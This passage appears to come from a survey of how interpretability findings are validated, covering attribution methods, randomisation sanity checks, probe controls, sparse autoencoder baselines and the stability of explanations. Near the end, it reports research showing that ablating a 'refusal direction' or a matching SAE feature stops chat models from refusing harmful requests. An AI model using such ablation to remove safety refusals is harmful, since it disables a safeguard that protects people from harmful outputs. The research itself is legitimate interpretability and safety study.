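where S is a set of other inputs, F is the model's output when it has only the inputs listed, and w_S is the weight given to that set. Occlusion uses a single set, which contains all the other inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, which averages over every possible set.

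In the loan example, occlusion gives the payslip and the tax return 0 each, because when one is removed the other still proves income. It gives the payment record 0.2. If SHAP treats a removed document as one the applicant didn't submit, it splits the 0.8 points for proof of income equally, giving the payslip and the tax return 0.4 each and the payment record 0.2. The results differ because occlusion measures how many points the applicant would lose without one item, while SHAP divides the whole score among all three.

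Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution can be faithful, which would make at least some of the conflicting methods wrong. This assumption seems too strict when the methods answer different questions. But theoretical analysis shows that some methods fail whatever the question. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image instead of reflecting the network's decision, which fits its poor results under ROAR.

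*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that attribution methods agree about them more often. This spares users a difficult choice between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because several methods can share a flaw.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

According to Deng and colleagues, the Shapley value has strong theoretical support because it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that satisfying axioms does not make a method useful for the questions people usually ask. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

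- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. In the loan example, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 − 0.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For example, in a model with a single feature x, such as income, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose an applicant has x = 2 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the score is x/2. In another, it is 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both models give this applicant a score of 1 and income an attribution of 1. Earning a little more would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

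The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user asks about, as an all-black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

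Now suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", and uses only the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each in the worst case across all models in the class. A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The proof relies on two models that have the same attribution but differ in exactly the way the user cares about.

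A worst-case result might not matter if the models that produce it were rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine very simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and with a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and by how much. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

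These results undermine a common reading of attributions, in which zero means that a feature has no effect and a positive value means that increasing the feature will increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. In the toy network at x1 = x2 = 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x1 an attribution of 1, although raising x1 further does not change the output. The attribution is still correct as a measure of how much x1 contributes to the difference between this output and the baseline output, since x1 accounts for all of it.

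*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that, even for very simple functions, one group of correlated features is enough to make it impossible to give each feature a faithful score. It proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features, which suggests giving the payslip and the tax return one joint score instead of dividing the credit between them.

Users still have several options under the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient can be used to answer it. For larger changes, a user can query the model directly, by trying random values of the feature and checking whether the output moves by more than a chosen amount. If a tenth of the values would reveal an effect, 22 tries will find it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The number of queries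 needed rises steeply when features have to vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

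## Whether a result survives comparison with a random network

A finding about what a network learned should disappear when researchers remove the learning, usually by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and keeping the architecture. If a method gives the same result on the trained and the randomized network, the result must come from something else, such as the input, the architecture or the method itself.

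In the toy network, a probe recovers x2 from the hidden layer without error. Suppose random weights make the first two hidden units h1 = 0.3·x1 + 0.5·x2 and h2 = 0.7·x1 + 0.1·x2. A linear probe can still recover x2 exactly, as (0.7·h1 − 0.3·h2)/0.32. The probe's success on the original network is no evidence that training made x2 recoverable. The claim that the output does not depend on x2 survives the comparison, because the output of a network with random weights would almost always depend on both inputs.

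### Randomising the weights behind a heatmap

An edge detector is a simple image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no trained network, yet its output can look like a convincing heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that guided backpropagation and its variants produce heatmaps very similar to edge detection. They devised a test to find out which methods depend on the network at all:

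1. Compute heatmaps for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmaps again.
3. Continue down the network until every layer is random. For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare the heatmaps from each stage with the originals.

They also randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network cannot have learned how images relate to their true labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

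Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Their heatmaps hardly changed no matter which layers were random. This fits the proof that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

The results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost immediately.

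The reason is that integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel by a gradient. Consider a linear model, whose gradient is simply its list of weights, and an image with two black pixels and two bright ones:

| Pixel value | Trained weight | Product | Random weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |

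Both heatmaps highlight the bright pixels and leave the black ones blank, although every sign has flipped. A person who looks only at the strength of the highlighting would see the same shape twice. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether a heatmap reflects the model.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the outcome of the comparison. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. For the trained network, that would be correct. The similarity would then come from the task and not from a fault in the method.

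Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, the network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso when the network had been trained on this task, but both photographs when its weights were random. It also passed a test on digits, in which the network had to detect whether the bottom half was missing. Plain gradients passed these tests too, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect the test is too weak to show which method is better.

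Their evidence consists of example heatmaps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. For ordinary photographs, however, a user would still see much the same heatmap if the network had learned nothing.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise a network's layers in order, starting from the output. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still compute what they learned, so even a faithful heatmap may keep some of its structure. The final stage, where every weight is random, is easier to interpret. A method can also pass for a bad reason. One that returned fresh random noise on every run would get a perfect score, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other.

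A later version of the test needs only the fully randomised network, which saves a great deal of computation. It compares how complex the heatmaps are instead of how similar they are. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as

score = (complexity for the random network − complexity for the trained network) / complexity for the trained network.

If the complexity rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. An edge detector scores 0 because its output is the same for both networks. *REPEAT* (2024), which uses this version to check estimates of uncertainty, treats a high positive score as desirable and a negative one as a bad sign. Unlike the original test, this version gives a low score to a method that produces equally complex noise for every network. It relies on the assumption that an explanation of a trained network should be simpler than one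 of a random network.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe may also have learned the task itself. Given enough training examples, a powerful probe could learn to label parts of speech from any vectors that identify the words, whether or not the network represents grammar.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes by randomising the labels. In the real task, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random tag, so "love" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. The probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

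They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP is nearly as good at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

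Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have this small lead because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Critics have questioned whether random tags are a fair comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag in every context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task only memorises, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probing method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below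 its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. The network also contributes, because its activations identify the words.

One alternative is to count the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that researchers do not need to tune the probe for selectivity when they use this measure.

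Researchers can also design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

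Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But the network may not have learned to encode it in training. The toy network with random weights encodes x2, and only a comparison with random weights would show that training made no difference.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of these models, including one that kept the trained embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens). As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before.

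A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. To score each description, the language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with constantly changing vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models. Earlier work had also found that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

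The likely explanation is that even a random transformer starts with the same vector each time it processes a word such as "Tuesday", and its random layers preserve much of the difference between that vector and others. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday" and almost nothing else. The description "the word Tuesday" is accurate and its high score is justified, but the feature reflects the input text more than anything the model learned.

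Heap and colleagues found that a different measure does separate the models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. In random models, it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they do not claim that SAEs extract nothing extra from trained models. They cite work on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

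SAE researchers seem to have accepted the result but attributed it partly to the automated procedure for describing features, judging by replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others relayed in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, published by the research group EleutherAI, makes the related criticism that a score based on a description depends on how good the description is as well as on how interpretable the feature is. It therefore adapts methods that need no description.

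### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with a known right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with the same number of directions and a target of 20 active at a time.

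They measured how well each SAE rebuilt the data and how closely its directions matched the true ones. The first measure is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the data).

When all the true features were equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features.

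In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The features they found were nearly all among the most common ones. Missing a rare feature hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can score well without recovering it.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

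- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They scored these SAEs on several benchmarks. Sparse probing uses the single most relevant feature to predict a concept, such as whether a text is positive, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The results for BatchTopK, with 160 features active at a time, were as follows:

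| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions remained competitive.

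The trained SAEs look better in the paper's appendix than in its summary. Across two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama-3-8B, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. These tests used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the remaining differences could be real but too small to detect.

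The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can move partway towards true features. A direction that combines 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a true feature obeys the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance (less than 10⁻³¹⁵) of lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction, but a direction can be informative without matching a feature that closely. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned a good deal. When its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their random starts, its score for causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and its score for sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

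The frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, though its encoder still learns. Its probing score is good evidence that an SAE can score well on this benchmark even if its directions are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and advises against using two of its measures. He finds the others noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

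### Dead salmons and multiple testing

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing scores are high because their SAEs for Gemma have so many features (73,728) that some will match almost any concept by chance.

Neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem in 2009. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

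Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with sentiment, and none of them has one. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 will pass by chance. If another 100 features do track sentiment and all of them pass, about five in six of the 600 passing features will be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, and the expected number of false discoveries would fall from 500 to 0.05. Such a strict threshold can miss real but modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05·k/10,000, and accepts the first k features. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features at or below 5%.

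*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the salmon result in an early transformer, BERT, with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but it would not rule out results that are far better than guessing and yet no better than those from a random network.

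To detect those, the paper runs the whole analysis on B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048). The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Sentiment probes did better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. The later layers did show a trend toward a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and survives processing by a random network.

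The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the difference was clear by the final layers. Comparing the trained model with these random networks separates what the embeddings contain from what the later layers add, which a comparison with guessing could not do.

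*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a broader conclusion: researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They should first state which questions about the network it ought to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions of D(the network's answer, the answer e predicts),

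where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a linear probe, the questions concern the labels of inputs, the possible explanations are linear classifiers, and D is the classification error. For a circuit, D might measure how much the output changes when a researcher ablates everything outside it. The paper asks researchers to report the remaining error, its uncertainty and the result for suitable alternatives, and to acknowledge when several explanations fit equally well.

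Besides using a fully random network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to see whether a result depends on that block, or use a partly trained network to see whether the result was present earlier in training. Shuffling the labels shows how well a method would do with no real pattern to find. The paper exempts exploratory work and describes comparison with a random network as a low bar.

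To pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005, a feature would have to be compared with at least 199,999 random networks. Far fewer are needed if researchers search as many features in each random network as in the trained model and keep only the best score from each. A feature in the trained model that beats the best scores from 20 random networks then has a p-value of 1/21, which already accounts for the number of features searched.

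## Whether a result is stable

To test whether an explanation is stable, a researcher changes something that should not matter, for example by adding a little noise to a photograph or changing the random seed of an SAE, and checks that the explanation stays the same. This differs from comparing a trained network with a random one, where the change should matter and a good explanation should change as well.

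### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers use the word "robust" for three different properties:

- An explanation is stable if it changes little when something irrelevant changes.
- A network is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its output.
- A finding is replicable if other researchers reach it again, for instance with their own code or on other models.

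A network's answer can stay the same while the heatmap for that answer moves to another part of the image. Several groups have also replicated the finding that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are unstable.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that networks whose outputs change smoothly around an input tend to have stable explanations there. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, cite work in which adversarially robust networks were also easier to interpret.

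### Measuring stability

Barez and colleagues propose separate formulas for changes of seed, settings and wording. The formula for seeds is

cross-seed agreement = Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / (K(K − 1)),

where K is the number of runs, Fᵢ is the set of features or components found in run i, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs. Align can be any measure of how similar two sets are.

Suppose a researcher searches for a circuit three times and finds four attention heads each time: A, B, C and D in the first run, A, B, C and E in the second, and A, B, F and G in the third. If Align is the share of heads that two runs have in common, it equals 0.75 for the first two runs and 0.5 for each of the other pairs. The agreement is the average over the three pairs, (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.58. This average doesn't show that A and B appear in every run while D, E, F and G appear only once.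 Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which findings recur and which depend on the seed.

The score should also be compared with chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and two random sets of four heads would share about 3% of their members on average. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about 69%, so 0.58 would be a poor result for circuits of that size.

For settings such as a pruning threshold, the formula is

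hyperparameter sensitivity = (highest score − lowest score) / average score.

If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 under three settings, the sensitivity is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Trying more settings can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it, so the sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if the studies try similar ranges of settings.

For wording, a researcher replaces the activations of some components and measures the effect s on the model's performance, for several paraphrases of each prompt. Then

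paraphrase consistency = average over prompts of [1 − Var(s) / E(s²)],

where Var(s) is the variance of the effect across paraphrases and E(s²) is the average of its square. If ablating a head costs 3 logits with one wording and 1 logit with another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 5, so the consistency is 0.8. If the effects are 1 and −1, it is 0. A tiny effect that is the same for every wording gets a perfect score, so the size of the effect needs reporting too.

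### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues tested heatmaps on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by randomly adding or subtracting 8. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. But the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average, whether the heatmaps came from plain gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed much less, so the low overlap is partly due to changes in how individual pixels ranked.

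Deliberate changes of the same size altered the explanations more. In one photograph, they moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, although the network still answered "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, an attack replaced, on average, three of the five training images ranked most influential.

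Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure instability with the ratio

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of scores that explains input x. They search the area around x for the x′ that makes this ratio largest. In one case, they found two photographs of a dog that people could hardly tell apart. A network gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for "bull mastiff", yet their gradient heatmaps looked very different. Methods that alter the input and observe the output, such as LIME, were generally even less stable than gradient methods.

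The toy network shows how this can happen. Its output is min(1, 2·x1), which stops rising when x1 reaches 0.5.

| x1 | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For these two inputs, the ratio is 2/0.02 = 100 for the gradient and 0.02/0.02 = 1 for integrated gradients. The gradient is correct at both inputs, because a slight increase in x1 raises the output at 0.49 and has no effect at 0.51. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that in real networks, too, a gradient heatmap correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the instability comes from the network. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, whereas a deep network's gradient changes in many places.

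### Different random seeds

An SAE starts from random weights determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and the data order the same. They then matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

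Two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. For 86.5% of the test passages, a language model given this description correctly identified whether the feature was active. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences to the training problem, which has many separate solutions that small adjustments cannot improve.

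Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. This is much higher than in the earlier experiment, but the model, the part of the network and the size of the SAE all differed, and this test compared only decoder directions. Most features had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. In the table, "stable" features recur in at least 95% of the other SAEs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

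| SAE design | Features active at a time | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable of the three, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction accuracy alone would mean choosing the least stable design.

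Unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings of words in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often concerned phrases or broader meanings.

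Taken together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different sets of features can describe the same region, just as two surveyors can map one field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Sharing a plane can therefore make features unstable, though some unstable features in real models may have another cause.

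### Different data

More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in that one. For an SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a second SAE would contain the same features.

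Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it end up with the same features as the data grow. These conditions include training reaching the best solution and that solution being unique, apart from the order of the features. In practice, at least one of these conditions seems to fail for some features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

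The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in the last layer of BERT. For neuron 221, the answer depended on where they looked:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
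| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a bag or pocket |

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text, so anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and a convincing but incomplete description. Random directions in activation space gave equally convincing results. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

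Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and similar, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Some directions do have the same meaning across collections, but a researcher can identify them only by checking several collections.

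An SAE can also miss a concept that is rare in its training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two SAEs for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They had the same size, settings and number of training tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on conversations with chatbots. The paper tested whether each SAE could reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones.

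One feature from the chat SAE did this better than 32 features from the web-text SAE combined. Ablating that feature was also slightly more effective than ablating the refusal direction itself at stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. The closest web-text feature seemed to represent harm in general and was often active on words such as "bomb". This is probably because text about harm is common on the web but harmful instructions are not, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by devoting one to them.

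The experiment used only one SAE for each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the seed. Lee and colleagues are wrong to cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features depend on the data, because Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed.

### Different ways to find and score a circuit

A circuit's score depends on how the researcher disables everything outside it. Suppose x1 in the toy network is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, and the proposed circuit is h1 alone. In the full network, the output rises from 0 to 1 when x1 does. If the researcher sets h2 to zero (zero ablation), the output still rises from 0 to 1, so the circuit reproduces 100% of the change. If the researcher instead sets h2 to its average of 0.5 (mean ablation), the output rises only from 0.5 to 1, and the score drops to 50%. The scores differ because the two methods test h1 with h2 fixed at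 different values.

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between two words. On a prompt where it strongly favors the correct word, ablating head A reduces that word's lead from 10 logits to 6. On a prompt where it favors the correct word only slightly, ablating head B reduces the lead from 1 to −1. A's effect is twice as large as B's in logits, but ablating A lowers the correct word's probability by only about 0.2 percentage points, while ablating B lowers it from 73% to 27%.

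The circuit found also depends on how the search is run. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the behaviour survives, and Barez and colleagues report that it is sensitive to the order of removal and the stopping threshold. Methods that train a mask to switch connections off usually find smaller circuits, but their results depend on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate. A single search therefore yields one of a range of possible circuits, and readers cannot judge how wide that range is unless the researchers repeat the search.

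### Replicating a finding about refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controls refusal in thirteen open chat models. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) repeated the main experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, including requests that had not been used to find it, while ablating a random direction of the same length did not. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The replication is small, and Leung could not run the test on the first model he tried, but the result with the random direction makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

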